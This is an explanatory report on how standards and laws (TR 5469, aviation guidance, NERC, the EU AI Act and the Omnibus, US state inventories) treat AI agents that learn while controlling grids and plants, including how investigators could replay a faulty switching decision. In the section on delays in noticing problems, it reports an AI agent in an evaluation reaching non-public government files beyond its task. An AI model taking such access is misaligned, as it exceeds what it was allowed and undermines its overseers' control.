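In 2024, ISO and IEC published their first guidance on AI in safety systems, technical report TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text. The report contains no requirements, but it gives an example of how to classify AI by its position relative to a safety function. The classification determines when the AI may learn.

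| Usage level | Position of the AI | When it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | During development only |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics | During development only |
| B1 and B2 | In the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system | During development only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | During development only |
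| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | Online learning possible |

Agents that control a plant probably belong at level C. The example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs its safety system, and an agent that moves valves almost inevitably does this. On this reading, an agent may learn online only if nothing it does can push the plant towards a shutdown. Only advisory tools and agents with very tight limits on their actions meet that condition.

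The classification also depends on how well engineers can check the technology. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, and Class II covers AI that needs additional methods. For Class III, the drafters knew of no adequate methods at levels A to C. They expect deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III, so there may be no accepted way to use even a frozen neural network in a safety function.

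Weekly retraining is easier to accommodate than online learning. The drafters distinguish between a robot adjusting its own weights and regular updates made through a managed process. Each Sunday's version of the hypothetical grid agent could therefore count as new development if the company tested it as such.

TR 5469 objects to continuous learning because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. New data also come mostly from common situations, so a model can get better at handling those and worse at handling rare ones. Reinforcement learning adds another danger, because the agent has to try actions to find out what they do. TR 5469 warns that a system which explores at random while connected to a dangerous process can pose as much risk as a robot that explores its surroundings.

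Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, doubts that TR 5469's description of AI fits control systems at all. In that description, a model holds knowledge, and a conventional algorithm consults it to produce an output such as a prediction. In the adaptive control systems Ladkin examines, the controller does not consult a model in this way. It receives a fixed set of information, sends commands to the equipment, and may also revise itself. The difference between predictions and commands matters less than he suggests, since TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example. His stronger point is that in a learning controller, the part that issues commands is also the part that changes. The drafters expect engineers to check the algorithm with existing methods because they assume it contains little knowledge of the task.

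ISO and IEC are writing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. The first part will contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says engineers are to use it alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The third contains examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The specification will also cover conventional safety functions placed around AI-controlled equipment, as at Yokkaichi.

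### Aviation

Engineers have flown aircraft with self-adjusting controls since the 1960s. NASA's third X-15 rocket plane had a system that raised its own gain, the strength of its response to an error, until it detected the start of an oscillation, then lowered the gain. On November 15, 1967, on its 65th flight, the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered, but the system then drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed and failed to reduce its gain. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

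The adaptive system, an electrical disturbance and the pilot's disorientation all contributed to the spin. The system adjusted itself by a simple rule that engineers had written, yet they hadn't foreseen how the rule would behave in those conditions. The 64 earlier flights could not have ruled out such an accident, because a failure-free record of that length supports only the claim that the aircraft would be lost on fewer than about 5% of flights.

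NASA returned to the idea in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, whose control system included a neural network. According to Ladkin, the aims were to let the pilot fly normally after damage had disabled some of the control surfaces, and to improve certain manoeuvres. The first aim is a good argument for learning in service, since nobody can test every way an aircraft might be damaged.

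In 2007, NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported mixed results from flights in which the aircraft behaved as if part of its tail had jammed. With the network adapting, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the pilot tended to set off an unwanted rolling oscillation. The flights took place over the sparsely populated Mojave Desert with a pilot on board, but a grid company can't try out an adaptive agent somewhere without customers.

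Engineers have also lacked a way to certify such systems. According to Ladkin, a 2010 review by Nguyen and Jacklin found that the usual method was to simulate the controller across as many conditions as possible. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 study for NASA by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, identified a more basic obstacle, which is that civil aviation certification assumes developers can specify and verify all of a system's correct behaviour before it enters service.

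A system might instead keep checking itself after approval. The US Navy prototype built by Goodman and colleagues was meant to include a component called the Certifier, which would predict how long the software would keep meeting its requirements and when it was likely to fail. The prototype could test a retrained model and replace its working one with it, with or without a person's approval. The team showed that such software can monitor and retrain itself, but they left experiments on prediction and certification to future work.

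Aviation authorities have since concentrated on models that stay fixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. The agency plans to proceed in small steps. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it does not give manufacturers a way to get a learning system approved.

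The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning explicitly excludes online learning and covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint draft from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, similarly covers models trained before approval. A manufacturer may be able to use these documents for a frozen neural network, but not for a controller like the one on the NF-15B.

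### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI, but not a method for approving a system that learns. In September 2024, the US, British and Canadian regulators issued a non-binding joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which suggests judging each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. By that test, a program that proposes maintenance dates needs much less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling.

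The US regulator's 2023 strategic plan for AI already included a scale of autonomy, which runs from machines that supply information to a human decision-maker to machines that decide without human intervention. The scale helps regulators estimate how much work an application will need, but it doesn't measure whether the software is learning. A frozen model could run a pump with no human involvement, and a model that only advises could be changing every hour.

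### The North American grid

NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, certifies the people who operate it. Its standards require the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time control desks with certified system operators. Operators must pass an exam to qualify. People also change after they qualify, so NERC makes their certificates expire unless they keep up their training.

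An operator's certificate is useful evidence when software only advises, because a qualified person judges each recommendation, but it is much weaker evidence when the software acts alone. If the hypothetical grid agent opens a line, the operator on duty may learn of it only afterwards.

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on the benefits and risks of using AI and machine learning for real-time operations in control rooms. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, the white paper doesn't bind grid companies, and it doesn't create a certificate for learning agents.

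The power industry has treated AI mainly as help for operators. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, describes a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The working group chose five uses to study in detail: forecasting renewable output, assessing grid stability, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving congestion. It warned that if people take less part in decisions, they may understand less about the effects of the software's actions. That would weaken the protection a certified operator provides, even if the operator can still overrule the software.

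### Where online learning is excluded

The standards and guidance fall into three groups.

| Position on online learning | Document or scheme | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Advice against AI and dynamic reconfiguration in safety functions at SIL 2 and above |
| Excluded | EASA guidance, 2024 | Covers only models that are frozen at approval |
| Excluded | ARP6983/ED-324, draft | First issue covers only models trained before approval |
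| Allowed only outside safety functions | TR 5469 | Possible where the AI cannot affect a safety function |
| No rule | FAA roadmap, 2024 | Treats learning AI as a separate problem, without a method of approval |
| No rule | Joint nuclear paper, 2024 | General principles |
| No rule | NERC operator certification | Certifies people |

There is a strong case for excluding learning agents from safety functions. Many of these functions are needed less than once a year, so an agent would have almost no real emergencies to learn from, and each change would move its behaviour further from what engineers had tested. A simple trip that closes a valve at a fixed pressure also doesn't need to improve with experience.

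Plants can also get much of the benefit of AI without putting it into their safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) argues that allowing AI into industries covered by IEC 61508, where it was previously forbidden, could help provide cleaner energy and more sustainable cities. But the steam savings reported at Yokkaichi came from an agent in ordinary control, with conventional safety functions still in place around it.

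Restricting learning systems will allow some accidents that those systems would have prevented. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that anyone who used AI in a safety system today would have to explain why they took the risk. He can imagine someday having to explain why he had not used it. Some people, he adds, say that day will never come, while others say it already has, perhaps in applications simpler than self-driving cars. Most of those applications could use a frozen model, so his argument supports admitting AI more than it supports admitting online learning. The best case for online learning is still the damaged aircraft, where the conditions are new and there is no time to retrain and test a model on the ground.

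Keeping learning software out of safety functions does little to control the agents already in use, because they work outside those functions. The hypothetical grid agent could learn online without breaching IEC 61508, since separate relays protect the lines, and NERC's operator certificates wouldn't prevent it either. TR 5469 would probably place the agent at level C and advise against online learning, but the company would be free to ignore this.

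## Which systems the rules cover and who must comply

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the broadest statute that could apply to learning agents in critical infrastructure. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. The Act calls a system's developer the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent staff to supervise the system.

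### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Making chemicals isn't on the list, so the Yokkaichi plant's agent would fall outside point 2 if the plant were in Europe. It could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment.

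The European Parliament and Council changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system with no safety purpose can therefore qualify solely because its malfunction would endanger people or property.

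The Omnibus also exempts AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience. The exemption does not apply if a failure would endanger "health and safety". Unlike the main definition, this limit doesn't mention property, so an optimiser whose failure could damage only equipment may still be exempt.

Recital 55, an older passage in the Act's explanatory introduction, makes it less certain that the rules cover grid software. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". In *Being Accountable is Smart*, Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) objected that a power grid needs voltage control, frequency control and load balancing both to function and to stay safe. Under the recital's wording, AI that performs these tasks could fall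 outside the rules because the grid can't function without it. The new definition should cover much of this software, since its failure can endanger people. But the Omnibus left the recital in place, and courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, although recitals can't override them.

The European Commission favoured a narrow reading of point 2 in draft guidelines published in May 2026, two months before the Omnibus became law. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, an AI system falls under point 2 only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting the harm or supervising another safety system. Tools that only optimise cost or performance fall outside it.

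The organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and unregulated at another. Organisations with this status don't have to disclose it to a supplier and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract. A supplier may therefore not learn that the rules apply until it receives the contract terms.

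The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, so a developer can't avoid the rules by adding a button for a person to press. Nor can a developer avoid them by splitting an agent into modules for forecasting, planning and sending commands, and then claiming that each is harmless. If the modules serve a high-risk purpose together, they count as one system.

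The classification nevertheless depends heavily on the intended purpose, which the provider defines. A developer could accurately describe the hypothetical grid agent as either a congestion optimiser or protection against overloads. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) do not settle disputes over such descriptions. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

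### The developer assesses its own system

Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before selling them or putting them into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, assess themselves through a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. Under the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies its own design and development process. An agent can therefore satisfy the Act without anyone having certified it.

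Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces, are in point 1 of the same annex and face a stricter rule. Their providers need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a government, unless they have fully applied recognised standards. Software that switches power lines does not need this outside approval.

Self-assessment is practical because few outside bodies understand both machine learning and grid operation, and requiring their review could create a long queue without improving safety much. But it also worsens the weaknesses of simulated tests, because only the developer has to examine the simulator.

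The Commission can later require outside assessment for critical infrastructure without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that these bodies can apply to assess. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, but the only codes for Annex III uses cover biometrics. Europe may therefore soon have organisations qualified to assess learning systems, but grid companies' suppliers would not have to hire one.

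A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment are exempt.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. An earlier proposal to tie the start date to the availability of standards was dropped. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension.

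Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a developer that lawfully sells one unit before December 2, 2027 can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

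This exemption is easy to apply to a product that stays the same, but the hypothetical grid agent is retrained 52 times a year, and somebody has to decide whether its design is still unchanged. The developer could argue that the design consists of the network's structure, its reward and the training procedure, and that only the parameters have changed. That argument is reasonable for one Sunday's update. After three years, though, the agent might handle a stressed grid quite differently from the version that earned the exemption, even if no single update was a significant change. The Omnibus has no test for such gradual change, and developers have a reason to install their agents before the deadline.

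### Machinery that keeps learning

EU product law sets stricter rules for some learning software. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers must involve a notified body in approving these components.

The Regulation also bars a machine's control system from making it act outside its defined task and movement space, and learning must not alter a safety function beyond limits the manufacturer set in its risk assessment. The software must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer or user must keep the data for a year so that authorities can check it. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. It is less clear whether a model that learned in the factory and is frozen when sold counts as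 self-evolving. If it doesn't, the strictest rules apply only to learning after sale, which safety engineers already avoid.

The Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. In the meantime, the Regulation's rules on self-evolving components remain, because the Omnibus amended only the provisions on essential requirements, standards and delegated powers.

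Some infrastructure contains machinery in the legal sense, such as pumps and compressors. A learning component that shuts down a compressor before it breaks apart could fall under the Regulation. An agent that only adjusts the compressor's speed to save power probably would not, because it performs no safety function. High-voltage switchgear is excluded. These distinctions are hard to justify by the size of the possible harm. A company that sells a learning sensor to stop a packing machine when a hand comes near needs outside assessment, while the developer of an agent that could black out a region may assess its own work. This is probably because Europe has had notified bodies for dangerous machines for decades but has never had them for grid control software.

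### When an operator takes on the developer's duties

A grid company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. A company that buys an agent begins as a deployer, but under Article 25 of the Act it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

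Retraining doesn't automatically transfer the developer's duties. In the hypothetical example, the developer retrains the agent every Sunday and remains the provider. If the grid company took over the retraining and followed a procedure included in the developer's original assessment, the developer would probably still be the provider. But if the company made an unplanned change that affected compliance, such as rewriting the reward so that the agent tolerates hotter lines or letting the agent disconnect customers, the company would have to carry out its own conformity assessment of an agent it hadn't designed.

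The new provider can't do that without the original developer's help, so the European Parliament and Council require the developer to supply sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption suits the maker of a general language model better than the seller of a grid agent, whose product may already be high-risk.

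It is fair to hold whoever changes a system responsible for the change, but the rule may discourage needed retraining. If a large data centre connects to the grid, for example, the agent may need retraining that the developer never planned for. A small utility might keep using the outdated model because retraining would make it the provider. The Act does not require retraining, although a deployer that notices a danger must tell the provider and stop using the system.

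Providers and deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a power company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. The lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized companies and to the slightly larger firms that the Omnibus calls small mid-caps. The Omnibus also added fines for original developers that fail to help a new provider, and for failing to sign the required written agreement with suppliers of models and tools. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, which matters because many utilities are publicly owned.

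National authorities will enforce the rules. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it excluded critical infrastructure. If a language-model developer sold its own grid agent in France, French authorities would supervise it.

### Binding rules and guidance in the United States

No federal law in the United States classifies AI systems the way the EU does. The high-voltage grid is subject to NERC's reliability standards, which are binding under section 215 of the Federal Power Act and apply to the grid's owners, operators and users, whatever software they use. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. If a learning agent's switching led to a violation, the grid company would be responsible, much as it would be for a dispatcher's mistake. The agent's developer would normally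 face no NERC penalty, whereas the EU puts most of the duties on the developer.

Other sectors have weaker rules. In Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?*, the consultant Patrick Miller gives water as the clearest example of a sector whose regulator requires little or no cybersecurity. In October 2026, an industry coalition asked CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology. Miller explains that such a directive would bind only federal civilian agencies, not private, municipal or cooperative utilities. CISA can't enforce its directives even against those agencies. Government auditors found that in February 2026, almost eight months after the deadline, 78 of 102 agencies had not fully carried out an earlier directive on cloud security. CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology doesn't bind utilities either.

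Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 addresses AI more directly. It mainly protects people's right to own and use computing equipment, but it also requires the deployer of an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The deployer writes it after putting the system into service, and the agent itself does not have to pass any test. The bill as introduced would also have required a way to disable the AI and return to human control, but the final act does not.

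NIST's framework is voluntary, and the agency is planning a version for critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note dated April 7 (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes a profile that would help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to suppliers. The profile is meant to address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and systems that get worse gradually instead of failing suddenly. One example is a plant monitoring system that detects when conditions have moved outside those in which engineers verified it. For the hypothetical grid agent, such a system would raise an alarm on the Tuesday when the data centre connects.

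The note was a plan for the profile, and NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* shows that the agency was still recruiting people to comment that month. The finished profile will be guidance, but it could gain some legal weight indirectly. A utility could require it in a purchase contract, and a Montana deployer could cite the profile as evidence that its own policy was reasonable.

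### Four systems under the rules

The table below applies the definitions to particular systems. The EU column assumes that the high-risk duties are already in force and that the system did not enter service early enough to be exempt.

| System | Likely position under the EU AI Act | What could change it | Position under NERC standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical grid agent | High-risk | A grid company without critical-entity status | Apply to the grid company |
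| Agent controlling 100,000 home batteries | Uncertain, probably outside | Critical-entity status, or evidence that a failure could cause a blackout | Mostly outside, since they exclude local distribution |
| Data-centre cooling agent | Outside | Removal of independent protection against overheating | Normally outside |
| Advisory tool whose advice staff always follow | Uncertain | Whether it supports critical decisions in real time | Apply to the grid company, whoever or whatever made the decision |

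The grid agent can open lines, so a false command from it could cause an outage. This weakens its developer's one good argument for staying outside the rules, which is that separate relays protect the lines. In its examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* does exclude a demand-forecasting tool partly because other systems handle the core safety functions, but that tool can't open a line. The examples also exclude software that warns a control room of possible outages, because a false warning does not itself create one. Relays would protect each line from damage, but they can also spread a blackout by disconnecting overloaded lines one after another, and a blackout endangers people who depend on medical equipment at home.

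Home batteries are harder to classify because each one alone is harmless to the grid. If each can deliver 5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them can deliver 500 megawatts. An agent that wrongly switched them all from charging to discharging would shift the balance of the grid by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The aggregator would say that its agent only buys and sells power to make money. Officials accepted a similar argument for software that forecasts grid imbalances. They acknowledged that its errors could affect the grid's stability, but they saw no direct link to harm. The link is more direct here because the agent controls the batteries. Even so, the aggregator might not be a critical entity, in which case the size of the swing wouldn't matter.

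The cooling agent is closest to the optimisation tools that the Commission leaves out. The Commission does treat AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but a cooling agent normally works alongside controls that protect the servers if it fails. Without those controls, overheating could destroy equipment. That risk alone would probably not make the agent high-risk, because the exception for optimisation software does not mention "property". The case for treating the agent as high-risk would be stronger if the building ran emergency call systems, whose failure could endanger people.

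Two of the Commission's examples could apply to the advisory tool, and they lead to different classifications. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. Software that detects anomalies so that an operator can check them is not high-risk, because it merely enriches the operator's decision. In a control room, the same program could fit both examples. The best way to reconcile them is to ask how much depends on the tool when the operator decides. On that reading, a program that proposes switching actions a day ahead, like TenneT's, is more likely to be outside the rules than one that drafts a plan within seconds of an overload, as in Hangzhou.

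Neither example covers staff who always accept the advice. In that case, an advisory tool has the same effect on the grid as an automatic agent, but the first legal test is the purpose the provider declared, and the provider may not know how control room staff use the tool. The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to design for the risk that people will rely on those systems too readily. The developer of an advisory tool that is not classified as high-risk therefore has no duty under the Act to find out whether anyone still questions its advice.

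## Access to data for operators and regulators

Checking whether control room staff still question a tool's advice requires records of what the tool recommended and what the staff did. Rules on data access have to settle who may see the records, what they may see, and how soon. Control room staff need to see a switching command within seconds because they may have to reverse it. The grid company's engineers can wait until the next morning for the measurements behind the command, and a regulator can usually wait several days. A right of "full access" is worth little if the company may delete the records before anyone with that right has seen them.

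### What each kind of access can show

| Access to | Question about safety it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Where does the company use AI, for what purpose, and who can overrule it? | How any of these systems behaves |
| Action logs | What did the agent do, and when? | Whether a better action was available |
| Sensor inputs | Did the agent have accurate information about the grid? | Whether it used the information well |
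| Model versions | Which version made a decision, and did an update change the behaviour? | Why training produced that behaviour |
| Training data | Had the agent met similar conditions before? | Whether it learned the right response to them |
| Reward definition | What result did the developer train the agent to seek? | Whether the agent achieves it |
| Permission to run the model | What would the agent do in conditions that haven't occurred yet? | How the real grid would respond |

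Regulators can test how an agent would respond to conditions that have not yet occurred only if they are allowed to run the model. In September, for example, an inspector could test the hypothetical grid agent on a simulated cold, windless evening instead of waiting for a real one in December.

Records of sensor inputs are useful only if the company keeps the values the agent actually received. Sensors age and data links lose readings, so engineers often clean the data afterwards, and the cleaned version can hide the error that misled the agent. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and any changes that users make, and deciding in advance who may read the logs.

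### Replaying one bad switching decision

Suppose that at 5:40 p.m. on a cold, windless Thursday in December the grid agent opens line 12. The power moves to line 7 and overloads it, relays disconnect that line too, and 40,000 customers lose electricity for three hours. Investigators could replay the decision in six steps:

1. They recover the inputs that the agent received at 5:40 (currents, switch positions, battery charge and forecast) and compare them with independent readings, such as those stored in the relays. A stuck sensor could explain the decision without any fault in the model.
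2. They load the model that was in service, together with the code that prepares its inputs, and give it the same inputs. It should open line 12 again. If the agent chooses partly at random, they also need the random numbers it used.
3. They list the actions the agent rejected, with their scores, and try each one in a grid simulator. Opening line 12 scored 0.62, discharging the batteries 0.61 and doing nothing 0.30. In the simulator, discharging the batteries prevents the outage.
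4. They give the same inputs to earlier versions. The January version discharges the batteries, as do all the others until August. Every version since the data centre connected opens line 12.
5. They compare the training data and the reward definition before and after that August update, to see what changed.
6. They check the SCADA records for when the command reached the switch, what the operators' screens showed, and whether anyone tried to reverse it.

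The scores in step 3 affect the remedy. A margin of 0.01 suggests that the company could refer close calls to a person. If opening line 12 had scored 0.95 and discharging the batteries 0.10, the agent would have been confidently wrong, and a rule about close calls would not have caught the error.

Suppose the developer overwrites the old model every Sunday. Investigators who arrive on Monday can test only the new version, which didn't make the decision. If it discharges the batteries when they give it Thursday's inputs, the update may have removed the fault, or the recorded inputs may be incomplete. They also can't test whether the January version would have opened line 12, so they can't use that result to determine whether the certifier missed a fault or later training introduced one, which may decide who is responsible.

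If a log omits the alternatives to the agent's chosen action, the omission matters less when the company has kept the model and its inputs, because engineers can recalculate the scores. Recalculating isn't enough if other software had already removed some options, for example because a battery was out for maintenance. Investigators then can't tell whether the agent preferred to open line 12 or had no other option. If the company kept only the entry "17:40, open line 12", they can't tell when the fault arose or whether the agent had a better option.

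Storage costs do not justify failing to keep these records. The agent makes about 105,000 decisions a year. At 100 kilobytes per decision, the inputs and scores would take up about 10 gigabytes, and 52 models of 100 megabytes each would add about 5 more. The training data would probably take up much more space, but the developer has to store it anyway to retrain the agent.

### Delay in noticing a problem

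Good records don't help until someone reviews them. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal evaluation gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), OpenAI operated both the models and the evaluation environment but, by its own account, did not learn of the access until August 11, about eight weeks later. On September 10, it emailed the agency that administers the portal.

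This agent did not control infrastructure, so the incident is evidence about detection, not about how grid agents behave. But Ampyx Cyber points out that a utility that buys an agent will usually see less of its activity than the developer can. In eight weeks, the hypothetical grid agent would make about 16,000 decisions, and the developer would replace it eight times. Access rules therefore need deadlines for both handing over the records and reviewing them.

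### Logs, incident reports and inspections under the AI Act

The record-keeping duties in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act apply only to high-risk systems, and they start in December 2027 for those in critical infrastructure. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in service. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who checked the result, but not for critical infrastructure. The developer of a grid agent therefore largely decides whether to log the alternatives it rejected. The developer has less freedom to omit the model version, because a log without it would be little help in identifying a modification.

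Articles 19 and 26, as passed in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is a short time for a power grid, where conditions repeat yearly. After the December outage, investigators might find that the company had already deleted the logs from the previous winter, the last time the agent faced similar weather. The rule covers only logs, so it does not require anyone to keep old models.

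Providers must monitor their systems after sale, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of these provisions, shows that monitoring must include interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This could matter a great deal on a grid, where the grid agent and an agent controlling home batteries might both respond to the same overload and together push power too far the other way.

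Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. *Post market monitoring*, an unofficial summary of the Act, lists deaths, serious harm to health, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as serious incidents. Power returned three hours into the December outage, so the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. It would still have to report the incident if, for example, someone died. The Act as passed in 2024 gives providers at most two days after becoming aware of a disruption of critical infrastructure to report it, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Providers do not have to report a wrong switching action that causes no harm, although such near misses are probably more common than outages and could reveal the same fault earlier.

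The 2024 text also forbids the provider to investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause without first informing the authorities. It is unclear whether this would stop the usual Sunday update, which could destroy the same evidence but is not an investigation. The developer could avoid the problem by archiving the old version before installing the new one.

On paper, national authorities have broad powers of inspection. Article 74 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. Providers may have to grant this access remotely. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other tests and audits have failed to settle the question.

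Source code would show how the developer trained the agent and probably how the developer calculated the reward, but not the learned policy, which is in the parameters. The Act expressly provides for access to parameters when a notified body assesses a system, but developers of grid agents assess their own systems. An authority that wanted to run the August version would probably have to rely on older product safety powers, which let it demand embedded software and acquire samples for examination. Those powers help only if a copy still exists.

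### Inventories in New York, Arizona and Connecticut

American state regulators have begun by asking where utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. Walton (2026) calls this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but at this stage the utilities describe their own systems.

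Each utility must make two filings by November 16, unless the commission's secretary grants an extension. The first describes each AI system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. The second covers the utility's rules for governing AI, including how it tests systems before use and how staff can override them. The order sets only these two filings, although the commission's chair said at the session that utilities would file every six months, as WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reported. Dennis DiBari, who presented the order for the regulator's staff, called it "step zero" and said he would propose requiring updates as new uses emerge.

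Arizona started earlier, but it requested information rather than ordering companies to provide it. In March 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson of the Arizona Corporation Commission opened an inquiry asking energy companies and larger water companies about uses such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). Arizona Public Service replied in April, and the commission scheduled a workshop for October 21.

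In Connecticut, the attorney general and the consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review in October. They want details of each AI system, its human oversight and its outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The attorney general's office said that it knew utilities were using AI but that the extent of their use was not public.

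A one-off inventory can describe a changing system's job better than its behaviour. If the hypothetical grid company filed one in November, the entry would record that the agent relieves overloads, sends commands without approval, and has an off switch. All of that would still be true after the next 20 updates, but it would not show that the agent had begun to open line 12 on cold evenings. The entry would become false if the company gave the agent a new task or removed a human check, as Swissgrid did when it turned its advisory tool into an autopilot. Reports every six months could miss such a change for almost half a year, so utilities should have to update the inventory whenever an agent's permissions change. The second filing should stay accurate for longer, because a testing procedure can stay the same from one version to the next, but it would not show whether anyone followed the procedure.

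An inventory may also be incomplete from the start. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry opinion article, claims that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise because vendors build it into other products. New York Focus reported that a 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller blamed "non-existent training" for leaving state agencies poorly equipped to identify AI, and predicted that the state's inventory would miss some uses.

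### Documents that change with the system

The European Commission's *Recital 71* says that developers should keep a high-risk system's technical documentation up to date throughout its lifetime, but it does not explain how to document an agent that changes every week.

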